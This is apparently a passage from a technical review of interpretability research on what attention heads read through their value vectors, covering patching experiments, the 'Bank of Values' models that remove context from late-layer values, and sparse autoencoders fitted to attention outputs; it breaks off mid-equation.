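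The inhibition heads' output mainly indicates whether to avoid the first or the second name in the text, whatever the names are. The token "John" alone could not supply that information.

### Ways the test can mislead

A swap may leave the model's answer unchanged even when a head reads stored context, because other heads carry the same information. GPT-2 small has four known inhibition heads. When Merullo and colleagues cut the main channel of one, a later head's preference for the right name usually fell by only 7 to 14 per cent. Backup heads may also take over when a head fails, as Kamath and colleagues suspected in the "Sally" experiment. It therefore helps to measure the head's own output as well as the final answer, and to swap values in several heads at once.

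The answer can also change just because the donor prompt, which supplies the replacement, has a different word at the attended position. The value vectors then differ even if they hold no context. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) controls for this with donor prompts that follow the same rule but use other random tokens. If the answer still changes, the effect must come from something the tokens have in common. A second control patches an equal number of heads from outside the proposed circuit.

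Every patched run also combines vectors that no real text would produce together. Replacing a vector with zeros is an extreme case, and the model may then fail because later layers have never received such an input, not because they depend on the missing information. A narrower swap disturbs the model less. For example, *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) replaces the key and value vectors at one input position only where the output positions read them, so everything else in the model still receives the originals.

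Some researchers replace only the part of a vector that lies along a learned direction, chosen because it has a large effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows how this can create an effect on attention. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two vectors, and $a$ the direction in which the attention score rises fastest, with a length that gives the rate. Swapping the whole vector changes the score by roughly $a^\top\Delta$. Swapping only the part along a unit direction $d$ changes it by $(a^\top d)(d^\top\Delta)$, and the largest possible value of this is

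$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(a^\top\Delta + \lVert a\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\big),$$

when $d$ points halfway between $a$ and $\Delta$. Suppose $a$ and $\Delta$ are at right angles and have lengths of 1 and 4. The full swap then leaves the score alone, but the partial swap can raise it by 2, which multiplies the token's weight relative to every other token by 7.4. Freezing the attention weights prevents this.

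### A location carried by value vectors

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest value-only experiment, in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text. They showed it a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The model answers after a colon, and they wanted to know what information reaches that colon from the word for the shape.

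The two runs differ in both the image and the question, so the word at the attended position differs too. The experiment is therefore designed so that transferring the word and transferring the location lead to different answers. Suppose the question in the donor run is about a star in the fourth panel, and the question in the patched run is about a heart in the second. If the swap transfers only the word "star", the model should give the letter inside the star in the patched run's image, wherever that star is. If the swap transfers the location, the model should give the letter in the fourth panel of that image. The word "star" does not contain a location, so the second answer requires stored context.

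The researchers replaced the value vectors that 16 heads read at the colon and left the queries and keys unchanged. The model then gave the letter at the donor's location in 87.5 per cent of cases. This fell to 47.3 per cent when they replaced only the values read from the word for the shape, and to 9.9 per cent when they replaced only those from the question mark after that word. For any other token, the figure was at most 0.2 per cent.

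The researchers also tested where the location comes from. Earlier heads compare the word for the shape with the image and write the matching location at that word. When the researchers transferred the output of these earlier heads, the answer usually followed the donor's location. But when the 16 later heads still read the original value vectors, the model gave the original answer in 99.8 per cent of cases.

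When eight of the earlier heads read the donor image's keys, the model used the heart's location in the donor image, and in 83.1 per cent of cases it gave the letter at that location in its own image. But replacing the image's value vectors at this stage left the answer unchanged in 95.4 per cent of cases. Gandikota and colleagues explain that these vectors hold the location of each panel, which is the same in both images.

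Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, compared attention weights with value vectors in text closer to ordinary use. Each prompt contains instructions, such as to cook vegan food, and a retrieved passage that either fits them or partly conflicts with them, such as a tiramisu recipe with eggs. Conflicting passages often led models to break the instructions. The researchers reran these cases using attention weights, value vectors or both from a run with a compatible passage, and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards a valid answer.

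In four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, replacing the values across the whole prompt achieved 65 to 83 per cent of the full repair, and replacing the attention weights achieved 8 to 15 per cent. The two shares do not add up to 100 per cent, which would be expected if weights and values also have a joint effect. What the heads read therefore mattered more than where they attended. But the passages use different words, so their value vectors would differ even without stored context, and the result does not show how much of what the heads read came from the surrounding text. Jiang and colleagues also report separating the answer information in the value vectors from surrounding context that affects whether the answer is usable, which is closer to a test of stored context.

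### Examples that inform one another

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "France Paris, Canada Ottawa, Japan", a model continues with "Tokyo". One simple explanation is that the model stores at each output word what that example shows about the task, and heads at the end of the prompt then combine this information.

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, tested whether this is enough in Gemma-2 2B. They cut the links between chosen positions by giving the reading position keys and values from a prompt of random words. The links they left intact let each output word read its own input, and let the end of the prompt read the output words and the new input. Then they added links between examples. With ten examples in the prompt, the accuracies were:

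| Task | Full model | Each example on its own | With links between examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Capitalising a word | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Person to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Copying a word | 100% | 96% | none needed |

For two of the tasks, the information stored at a later example must therefore include something about the earlier ones. The added links carry fairly general information. In the capitals task, replacing the earlier outputs seriously reduced accuracy only when the replacements were not capitals, and exchanging earlier examples for other valid ones did not reduce it. The same links recovered at least 90 per cent of the full performance in the 9B and 27B versions of the model.

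These swaps changed keys and values together. In a separate test, Bakalova and colleagues replaced either the keys or the queries used at the end of the prompt with those from another prompt for the same task. Accuracy changed by at most 4 percentage points, and they concluded that the information travels only through the value vectors. The test supports this conclusion but does not fully establish it, because the donor prompts had the same task. It shows that attention does not depend on the particular examples, but attention might still change if the examples showed a different task. Swapping in only the values from another task would settle the question.

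A harder version of the past-tense task shows more directly that an example's record depends on its neighbours. Verbs such as "put" have the same form in both tenses, so an example that uses one fits copying the verb just as well as changing its tense. When seven of the ten examples used such verbs, the full model still got 95 per cent right. Without links between examples, it got 56 per cent right, and in most of its errors it copied the verb.

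Replacing what the ambiguous examples passed on had little effect, so the model does not seem to rely on them borrowing the task from the clear ones. When the researchers replaced the clear examples' keys and values in the best reduced circuit with those from a prompt in which every example was clear, accuracy fell from 90 to 46 per cent. The information stored at a clear example such as "walked" therefore seems to change when the prompt also contains ambiguous examples, in a way that lets it override them.

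Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) first proposed, in *Label Words are Anchors*, that the labels of examples gather information in early layers and that later layers read it out. Bakalova and colleagues confirmed the reading step with interventions and showed that it is not always sufficient. They also found an exception to the idea that labels record how outputs relate to inputs. In the athlete task, mismatched pairs of people and sports worked almost as well as correct ones, so the model seems to need only the two categories.

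### Words and names that end in a shared token

If a tokeniser splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane", the last token reveals little about the word. A head that reads the whole word from "ane" must be using information that earlier layers brought there.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that appear to pass on more than the next token in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Each test prompt repeated a random sequence of tokens that ended in a multi-token word. The researchers took a head's output from just before the word's second occurrence, inserted it into a prompt where the word had not occurred before, and measured the change in the probability of the word's second token. A head that passes on only the next token would do little to raise this probability. When random tokens replaced the word, the strongest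 effect of any head was at most a third as large.

When the model is about to repeat "windowpane", ordinary copying heads attend to "window", and the newly identified heads, which Feucht and colleagues call concept induction heads, attend to "ane". Removing the concept induction heads damaged translation and synonym production but had no effect on copying nonsense. Removing the ordinary copying heads damaged the copying of nonsense but not translation or synonym production. With 32 of the copying heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat word for word.

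The concept heads also carry a word's meaning independently of its language. The researchers took the output of 80 of these heads from a prompt translating Spanish into Italian and inserted it into a prompt translating Japanese into Chinese. The model then translated the Spanish word into Chinese.

These experiments replace a head's whole output, which combines its attention weights and values over all positions, so they do not isolate the value vector at "ane". But the output contains information about the word, and the head attends mainly to the word's end, so the result is difficult to explain unless that position stores context. That context may only be the rest of one word, which is much less than the subject of a paragraph.

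A model has to associate the token "Jordan" with basketball after "Michael" and with fantasy novels after "Robert". In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) proposed that early layers add facts about a subject at its last token, and that later heads read the requested fact from there. The facts come from the model's weights, but which facts the layers add depends on the earlier tokens. So a value vector can depend on context and still contain much information that isn't in the text.

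The first step of this account differs between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP layers matter most in GPT-type models, but finds that attention layers matter more in models based on Qwen. The second step, reading from a last token, is not limited to facts about people and places, since concept induction heads also do it in copying and translation.

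### Looking back for who has what

The information stored at a word can also be that word's place in a story. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and asked what one of the characters believes a container holds. They used 80 stories whose questions the model had answered correctly, and also report results for two other models.

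According to Prakash and colleagues, the model numbers the characters, objects and drinks in order of appearance. At each drink, it stores the numbers of the corresponding character and object. These numbers serve as an address that later heads can find through their keys. The same position also holds a payload, the information that the heads retrieve through their values. The researchers call this procedure a lookback.

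To test this account, they made a second version of each story with the two sentences in reverse order. They then replaced the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" with the vectors at the same words in the reversed story, which changed the stored order but not the words. When they did this in layers 33 to 38, the model answered with the wrong drink, as predicted. "Beer" was now marked as belonging to the second character, so a question about Carla led the model to it.

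Since the vectors belong to identical tokens, this is strong evidence of stored context. But the swap replaces the whole residual-stream vector, so it changes both the address and the payload. The account involves two lookbacks. In the first, the payload is the drink's number, which is stored context passing through the values. In the second, the model uses this number to find the drink and retrieve the word itself, so this lookback needs stored context only for its keys, like the induction head that matched rhymes.

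Some evidence supports the first lookback at the end of the prompt. In layers 34 to 52, the vector there contains a pointer to one of the drinks but not yet the drink itself. When the researchers transferred this vector to another story, the model named the drink in that story's corresponding place, even though it was the right answer in neither story. However, the first character in these stories always has the first object and the first drink. The pointer could therefore be the character's number, which the model might have obtained without reading from the drink's position.

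### Commas, articles and other words with little content

A comma has almost no meaning by itself, so any specific information in its vector probably comes from the text around it. Several studies suggest that models use such tokens to hold context, though the evidence varies greatly between models.

In an early example, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) identified a direction in a model's activations that represents positive or negative sentiment. Removing this direction everywhere reduced the model's above-chance accuracy in classifying film reviews by 76 per cent, and removing it only at commas reduced that accuracy by 36 per cent.

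Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, studied context in general by training a second model to reconstruct the preceding text from the vectors at a single token. Across OPT, Phi and Llama models, this worked best from articles, similar words and punctuation, and worst from nouns. The method measures what another model can recover from a position, which may be more than the original model uses.

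They then deleted punctuation or common function words from the input. Without punctuation, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B fell from 43.0 to 41.9 per cent on a test of academic knowledge, and from 38.8 to 35.9 per cent on questions about long texts. Deleting function words lowered the scores to 36.5 and 33.1 per cent, respectively. Deleting only the articles made almost no difference on the long texts. These results are weak evidence about stored context, because deleting a word removes its grammatical function along with anything stored there, and deleting "not" or "before" can change the meaning of a sentence.

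Researchers can change the vectors inside a model while leaving the text intact. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three models to answer questions such as "Is Harry round?" from a few facts and rules. They set to zero either the vectors of full stops and question marks or all the other vectors. In GPT-2, the punctuation vectors were necessary and sufficient for good accuracy in five of the twelve layers. The same was true in one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and in no layers in Gemma.

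Part of the GPT-2 result may be less surprising than it looks. The question mark should matter in the late layers because it is the last token of the prompt, where a model of this kind normally produces its answer. Swapping the vector at the first full stop is more informative. The researchers replaced it with one from a text that began with another fact, such as "Ben is purple", and then asked about Ben. The effect peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2 and in DeepSeek, where it rose from about 20 to about 60 per cent. It was negligible in Gemma. The Gemma result agrees with that of Bakalova and colleagues, who could cut nearly all links through separators in Gemma-2 with little harm, though doing so reduced accuracy from 95 to 85 per cent on their ambiguous prompts.

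In a more recent example, Gandikota and colleagues found that when their model lists the letters in several panels, the comma after each letter stores the position in the image that the list has reached. When they copied the comma's vector from layer 20 into a run that had not yet written anything, the model skipped the first answer and went on to the next in 91 per cent of cases.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, propose as a general rule that words take in more context when they carry less information by themselves. They tested 800 words in ten models with up to 32 billion parameters. To measure how much information a word carries by itself, they inserted it into 150 questions, such as one about the gender of the word, and recorded how far it moved the model's answer from the average over all the words. To measure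 how much context the word absorbs, they compared its vectors across 128 sentences. The less information a word carried, the more its vectors varied.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which depends on direction, not length. If two words receive the same addition from their surroundings, the word that contributes less to its own vector will have the vector that changes direction more. A more variable vector may therefore contain no more context than another, but less of everything else, though context would still make up a larger part of it.

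Cho and colleagues also saved the vector of "he" after a name such as "Newton", substituted it for the vector of "he" in other prompts, and measured how much the model's answers changed. Male names changed "he" more than they changed "she", and nouns for people and animals changed "who" more than "which". So words with little content absorb more from some preceding words than from others, and what they absorb can affect the output.

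### What the swaps leave unmeasured

These experiments are strong evidence that heads pass on more than the identity of the attended token. In the image task, value vectors alone carried a location that the word did not specify. The experiments on identical tokens also rule out token identity as the explanation, although most of them change keys as well as values.

These interventions show much less about how heads behave on average. Gandikota and colleagues chose the 16 heads with the largest effect out of 1,152, and designed a task that requires information to pass through an intermediate word. The answers in the stories and the ambiguous examples also depend on relations between words. A head that had no effect on these tasks may or may not read stored context in other texts.

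Cho and colleagues' rule makes the average harder to guess. Words with little content absorb the most context, but the researchers also found that words with more content align better with the directions that heads read most strongly through their keys and values. The positions that hold the most context may therefore not be the ones heads take the most from. Cho and colleagues leave open whether some words absorb context first and then become important sources in later layers.

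Estimating the typical share would require removing the stored part of every value vector, keeping the weights fixed, and measuring the loss on ordinary text. However, removing so much at once from an existing model would give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Training a model without contextual value vectors from the start, as in the Bank of Values experiments, avoids that problem.

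## Training models whose values carry no context

He et al. trained language models in which the value vectors in the last third of the layers depend only on the token attended to, not on what earlier layers have written at its position. A head's value vector for "good" in those layers is therefore the same in every text. The models still predicted unseen text slightly better than standard transformers did. This is the strongest evidence against assuming that heads need the context stored at the positions they attend to.

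### Changing only the values

In the simplest version, late heads compute their value vectors from the token's embedding $e_j$ instead of the full residual-stream vector $x_j$:

$$v_j = W_V\,x_j \quad\longrightarrow\quad v_j = W_V\,e_j .$$

Queries and keys still draw on the surrounding text.

The smaller models had 12 layers and 135 million parameters. He and colleagues measured the models' loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better.

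| Value vectors | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Standard in all layers | 0.854 |
| Context-free in the last four layers | 0.845 |
| Context-free plus context-dependent in the last four layers | 0.845 |
| First-layer values reused in all twelve layers | 0.872 |

Between 0.854 and 0.845, the late layers gain direct access to the token's identity and lose the context in their values. Adding the context-dependent part back while keeping that direct access makes no difference to three decimal places. So the improvement comes from the token's identity, and once a late layer has that, context in its values adds almost nothing to average prediction.

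Context-free values seem to work less well in earlier layers. Reusing the first layer's values, which are always context-free, in every layer made the model worse than the standard one. Sharing one set of values across all layers could itself be harmful, but learning separate context-free values for every layer also gave a clearly higher loss than using them only in the last third of the layers.

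### The Bank of Values

A context-free value depends only on the token and the layer, so a model can look it up instead of computing it. In the Bank of Values, the final design by He and colleagues, each layer in the last third of the model has a table with one learned vector per vocabulary token, and a learned coefficient scales the layer's attention output. Sharing one table between layers or fixing the coefficient at 1 raised the loss. Keeping the standard values alongside the table lowered the loss only slightly.

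The tables add many parameters. In the larger model, which has 24 layers and 780 million parameters, eight tables with 32,768 rows of 1,536 numbers add about 400 million. Looking up a row takes very little computation, but the tables can store facts about tokens that a standard model has to fit elsewhere. The version that computes values from the embedding is therefore a cleaner test of whether context matters. These results come from training with equal computation, on about 8 billion tokens:

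| Value vectors in the 780M model | Bits per byte | Average benchmark score | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.722 | 0.260 | 0.396 |
| Computed from the embedding, last third | 0.719 | 0.259 | 0.396 |
| Bank of Values, last third | 0.714 | 0.272 | 0.416 |
| First-layer values, last third | 0.718 | 0.242 | 0.380 |
| First-layer values, every layer | 0.741 | 0.210 | 0.230 |

The average covers 21 benchmarks, with each accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores about 0. SQuAD tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage.

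Removing context from eight layers improved the benchmark scores only when the tables were added. Without them, the scores barely changed. The versions with and without tables are equally expressive in the view of He and colleagues, who suspect that the Bank of Values does better partly because it needs less computation per token and can train on more tokens. However, the eight tables can vary independently, whereas values computed from the embedding all start from the same vector, so the tables' extra capacity may explain much of the gain.

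### Results on individual benchmarks

With 100 billion training tokens, the Bank of Values lowered the loss from 0.671 to 0.663 and raised the average benchmark score from 0.334 to 0.351. The difference in loss was the same after 8 billion tokens, so longer training did not narrow it.

The model improved on 16 of the 21 benchmarks. Accuracy rose even on questions about a passage, from 50.6 to 53.1 per cent on SQuAD and from 34.2 to 37.2 per cent on CoQA. The largest drop was on logic puzzles from the LSAT, an American law school entrance exam, where accuracy fell from 30.0 to 18.7 per cent. The Bank of Values had been ahead on the same puzzles after 8 billion tokens, so this drop may be mostly noise.

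Scores on Winograd, WikiData and ARC-Challenge declined at both training lengths. Winograd is the most interesting of the three because it tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Accuracy fell from 65.9 to 64.5 per cent in the shorter runs and from 76.6 to 74.0 per cent in the longer ones. A model that added table vectors to standard values in every second layer scored 69.2 per cent after the shorter training. We would expect these results if resolving pronouns relied on context in late values. But on Winogrande, a larger benchmark of the same kind, the Bank of Values scored higher after the longer training, at 60.9 against 58.1 per cent.

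The additive model also scored higher on SQuAD, with 43.9 per cent against 41.6. Across all the benchmarks, the Bank of Values scored higher than the additive model in ten comparisons, lower in eight and the same in three. Because the two models have tables in different layers, these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of context.

### Earlier designs that reuse token information

The idea of giving late layers direct access to tokens is older. In ResFormer, a design from Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Value Residual Learning*, each layer mixes the first layer's values into its own:

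$$v_j^{(n)} = \lambda_1\, v_j^{(1)} + \lambda_2\, W_V^{(n)} x_j .$$

In an 8-layer model with 82 million parameters, mixing ordinary and context-free values equally lowered the loss from 2.739 to 2.712 (on a different scale from bits per byte). Doing the same with queries or keys raised the loss slightly, to 2.742 for queries and 2.746 for keys. Extra information about the token's identity thus helped when added to the values, which determine what heads write, but not when added to the queries or keys, which determine where heads attend.

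Zhou and colleagues also tried using only the first layer's values in the last three layers, without any contextual values. The loss was 2.696, better than the standard model's and in line with the later Bank of Values result. Adding the contextual values back, with the first layer's values weighted five times as heavily, lowered the loss to 2.687. Some of that improvement may be due to the values' scale, since the Bank of Values also benefited from an adjustable coefficient.

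SVFormer uses the first layer's values in every layer. On sequences of 2,048 tokens it did worse than the standard model, with a loss of 2.774 against 2.739. On sequences of 64,000 tokens it did slightly better, with 2.749 against 2.753. SVFormer learns faster at first and the standard model later overtakes it, but this happens later in training when sequences are longer. The result at 64,000 tokens therefore doesn't show that long texts need less context in the values. A short training run can make context-free values look better than they are, so it matters that the Bank of Values kept its lead up to 100 billion training tokens.

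SkipV1Former replaces only half of the value heads in each later layer with those of the first layer. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Representation and Reducing KV Cache via Skip Connections*, report a lower loss than standard attention at five sizes from 60 million to 3 billion parameters, with 2.652 against 2.664 at the largest. Replacing more than half of the heads hurt performance in a 355-million-parameter model. Since the other heads keep their contextual values, the results show that models benefit from token identity at larger scales, but not that they can work without contextual values.

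When a model learns how much token identity to mix into its values, it tends to use more in later layers. *modded nanogpt lambdas* (snimu, 2025) reports the weights one 16-layer model learned for token tables added to the standard values. They were about 10 per cent in the first three layers, 25 per cent in the two layers before the last and 45 per cent in the last. These weights come from a single training run and don't measure how much each part affects the output. Removing the tables from early layers made a similar model worse (snimu, 2025, *modded nanogpt value embeddings*), so even a small weight can matter.

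*Memory Attention* (Kang, 2026) reports the closest thing to an outside test of the Bank of Values. Kang replaced the values in all 24 layers of a model with token tables. The model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on WikiText rose from 31.8 to 32.9, even though the tables added 190 million parameters. When Kang added each position's key, which contains context, to the table's vector, perplexity fell to 29.8. This supports the finding that removing contextual values from every layer makes a model's predictions worse, but the experiment did not test removing them only from the last third of the layers.

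### What remains for the attention weights

In a Bank of Values layer, leaving out the scaling coefficient, the head's output is

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O\, E[t_j],$$

where $t_j$ is the token at position $j$ and $E[t_j]$ is its row in the table. Only the weights $a_{ij}$ depend on context. It follows from the design that any information these heads pass on about the surrounding text, beyond the identities of the tokens they attend to, has to be in the weights.

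The weights can carry such information in two ways. First, strong attention to one token rules out higher-scoring competitors, by the softmax bound. Second, because the keys still contain context, a head can select only tokens that earlier layers have marked in a certain way. Suppose one head attends to adjectives marked as negated and another to adjectives without that mark. Each head has its own value vector for "good", which is the same in every text, and training can make the first head's vector mean "unfavourable" and the second's "favourable". Together, the two heads then give the destination token the right meaning, which a single head could do if its values carried context.

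The results suggest that selection, broadly understood, can carry whatever context the late layers need to move. But they may not need to move much, because the first two thirds of the model still have contextual values and could already have brought most of the relevant information to the destination. One could test this by replacing the late attention weights in a trained Bank of Values model with averages that depend only on distance. If the loss hardly rose, the weights would not be carrying much context.

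One result suggests that late attention layers are useful once they have access to token identity. Zhou and colleagues removed attention or MLP layers from trained models, starting with the last. Removing attention layers harmed the standard transformer much less than removing MLP layers did, but the difference was smaller in ResFormer.

It is also unclear why late layers benefit from token identity. The vectors at different positions may grow more alike with depth, which would make the original tokens harder to recover. *ARLoop* (2026), a study of transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, offers this as an explanation for why value residuals prevented a training failure. If this explanation is right, context-free values help by keeping tokens distinct, and we can infer little from their success about how useful stored context is.

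### Whether ordinary models use the context they have

A standard model may come to rely on contextual values in its late layers, even though a model trained without them can learn to manage. The patching experiments showed that some heads read stored context through their values. This is compatible with the Bank of Values because many of those heads may be in earlier layers.

The stories about characters and drinks fit this division well. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, so the pointer to the right drink is in place before the last third begins. A Bank of Values layer could then fetch the word itself, because that step needs stored context only in the keys. GPT-2 small fits the division less well, since two of its four inhibition heads are in layer 8, the first layer of its last third.

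In a follow-up on Qwen3-8B, an ordinary 36-layer model, *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what other words in a prompt store about a name. The prompts gave a name, such as Einstein's, and asked the model to repeat it. When the researchers stopped the final position from reading the name directly, almost all the answers were wrong, so the surrounding words had not stored the name in a form the model could use.

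Those words still affected the answer. When they could not attend to the name but the final position could, the model often gave a different name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five types of prompt, it frequently gave a wrong answer because the late layers attended less to the name. Restoring that attention fixed almost all of these errors, which means that in these cases the stored context helped the model find the name but did not contain the name the model gave.

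However, adding "a physicist" after "Einstein" let the model recover the name more often without reading it directly, though most answers were still wrong. Adding "a human" or the wrong profession hardly helped. The test checks only whether other positions store the name. It does not show what late heads read at the name itself, where earlier layers may have added information about the rest of the sentence.

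Ordinary value vectors contain useful information. *LLM-based Embeddings: Attention Values Encode Sentence Semantics Better Than Hidden States* combines values from different words and layers to represent a sentence's meaning. But a combination of context-free values would also reveal which words the sentence contains, so the method's success does not show how much of the meaning comes from context stored in the values.

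Larger models might also use late values differently. Zhou and colleagues found that value residuals still helped in a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on about 200 billion tokens, but that model kept its contextual values. The largest model from which He and colleagues removed contextual values had 780 million parameters. A larger model has more layers after the point where context becomes available, and it may use some of them for reasoning that the 21 benchmarks barely test.

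## Learned feature dictionaries for attention layers

In a Bank of Values layer, a researcher can look up every value vector in a table and still not know what the heads convey about context, because that information is in the attention weights. Learned feature dictionaries have a similar problem because an SAE describes only the vectors it is trained on. Its features therefore depend on whether those vectors come from before or after the head applies its attention weights.

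### A label that fits nine sentences in ten

In the film example, the value vector for "good" can come to mean "favourable verdict, nothing negates it". Suppose a dictionary has one feature for the direction of that vector. How active the feature is depends on where the researcher fits the dictionary:

| Vectors in the dictionary's training data | "The film was good, so" | "The film was not good, so" |
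|---|---|---|
| Value vectors, read at "good" | 1 | 1 |
| The head's output, read at "so" | 0.92 | 0.02 |

A researcher using the first dictionary would label the feature "the word 'good'", which correctly describes when the feature is active but not what the head carries to "so". The second dictionary distinguishes the two sentences, yet the researcher may choose the same label, because the activation traces back only to "good". If "not" occurs in one in ten of these sentences, the label predicts the activation correctly in the other nine, and the exception looks like noise. To find the better label, the researcher has to compare sentences with and without "not".

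A table of tokens and outputs invites the same mistake, since it has a single row for "good".

Stored context is easier to find than information from selection because it is part of the value vector and can have its own feature. A dictionary learned from value vectors can therefore reveal stored context but not information from selection, while a dictionary learned from outputs mixes the two.

### SAEs on attention outputs

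Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on attention layers in GPT-2 small and two other models. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces a weighted sum of value vectors that is 64 numbers long. They joined these 12 sums into one vector of 768 numbers and trained an SAE on it, so a feature could draw on several heads.

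Leaving out a constant bias and the final step that sets negative values to zero, a feature's activation at position $i$ is

$$f_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\; w_h^\top v^h_j ,$$

where $v^h_j$ is head $h$'s value vector for source $j$ and $w_h$ is the part of the feature's encoder that reads that head. Each term belongs to one head and one source position, so a researcher can see where the activation came from. But the formula takes the attention weights as given. The absence of "not" raises the weight on "good" from 0.02 to 0.92, and the formula credits all of the resulting activation to "good".

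In GPT-2 small, between 3 and 21 features were active at a typical position, depending on the layer. When the researchers replaced a layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 76 to 99 per cent of the layer's benefit to its predictions. They inspected 30 random features per layer and judged about 80 per cent of them interpretable.

Many of the features represent induction for one particular token. In a small two-layer model, for example, one feature is active when "board" followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, as in "blackboard … black". In a million tokens, Kissane and colleagues found 68 places where this pattern was present but the feature was inactive. Often, induction favored another token even more strongly. Competition for attention could explain this, because a better match elsewhere takes attention weight away from "board". If so, the feature represents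 something like "'board' is next, and no other match is better". The test did not distinguish this explanation from others.

Dictionaries can also suggest differences between heads that seem to do the same job. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5. One had features active mainly when at least two tokens in a row matched the earlier text. On repeated random tokens, this head's average attention to the token that induction predicts rose from under 0.3 to over 0.7 as the match grew longer, while the other head's started at 0.7. When the researchers changed one token in real texts with long matches so that only a single token matched, attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05 in the first head but was still 0.43 in the second.

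Strong attention from the first head therefore indicates a longer match, even if both heads copy the same token. As with the concordance heads, the strength of attention carries information about the match, not about the tokens the head passed over.

Kissane and colleagues also inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. They found that all ten were closely related in only 14 heads, and so estimate that about 90 per cent of the heads perform at least two different tasks. One head in layer 10 copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also completes web addresses. Removing it raised the loss on both tasks more than removing any other head in the layer did. Luger and colleagues found a head with three distinct behaviours in a much larger model.

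### Names before and after "and"

Kissane and colleagues also used the dictionaries to answer an open question about the sentences in which John gives something to Mary. Earlier research had shown that inhibition heads in GPT-2 small receive a signal about the position of the repeated name, but not what aspect of the position it represents. The team removed features one at a time from the layer-5 output at the second "John" and found three that mattered. All three respond to repeated names but differ in whether the name first occurred before or after "and".

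To check this without SAEs, the researchers replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with those from a different prompt. This prompt had other names and extra text in two places, but the repeated name was on the same side of "and". The model kept 93 per cent of its preference for the right name, on a scale where removing these outputs counts as zero. When the other prompt differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", the model kept 43 per cent. The signal therefore depends on the word "and", not simply on whether a name is first or second in the sentence.

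All three features come mostly from one induction head, and its attention pattern would suggest ordinary induction in every case. In "John and Mary went … John", the token after the earlier match is "and", so copying that token is enough to convey that "and" followed the name. In "Mary and John went … John", the head would attend to "went", which does not by itself indicate that "John" came after "and". That information could be context stored at "went", or it could come from another head. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities because it replaces the outputs of whole layers.

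The SAEs are not accurate enough to trace the rest of the circuit. The inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, and replacing either layer's outputs with reconstructions noticeably weakened the model's preference for the right name. The SAEs also don't explain the QK circuits, as Kissane and colleagues acknowledge.

Combining these dictionaries with SAEs on the residual stream fills part of this gap. QK attribution splits a score that determines which name a later head attends to into terms for pairs of features. Over 100 prompts, eight pairs account for 62 per cent of the variance in these terms. The pairs increase attention to the other name when the repeated name comes before "and", and reduce attention to the repeated name when it comes after. So the inhibition heads sometimes help by increasing attention to the correct name, as well as by inhibiting the repeated one.

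### SAEs on value vectors

Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on concatenated value vectors from several heads. They used layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model because these had the clearest induction heads. They trained one SAE on each layer and a third on both. At equal reconstruction error, the two-layer SAE needed about half as many active features as the two single-layer SAEs combined. They consider this significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers.

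However, the result may have a simpler explanation. A feature in the residual stream at layer 4 may still be there at layer 10, and the value vectors in both layers can then contain it. It would add two active features across two separate SAEs but only one in a joint SAE. If every active feature persisted in this way, the joint SAE would need exactly half as many active features as the two separate SAEs combined. The result is therefore good evidence that value vectors in different layers share features, but weaker evidence that heads in those layers divide a single behaviour between them.

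It also provides no evidence about information from selection, since value vectors are the same whatever weight they later receive.

### Five attention behaviours in two heads

The idea that attention behaviours might overlap across heads came from toy models. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Conerly describe one that shows the overlap directly. They generated five attention behaviours, each with a fixed random OV matrix and a new random attention pattern for every input. They applied these to random vectors and set negative values in the sum to zero. A smaller model with only two heads had to reproduce the result. It received the five patterns and learned coefficients that mixed both the patterns and the OV matrices from five into two.

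Let $m_k$ be the two coefficients for behaviour $k$, $a^k_{ij}$ its attention weights and $W_k$ its OV matrix. Before negative values are set to zero, the small model's output is

$$\sum_k \sum_l \,(m_k \cdot m_l) \sum_j a^k_{ij}\, W_l\, x_j .$$

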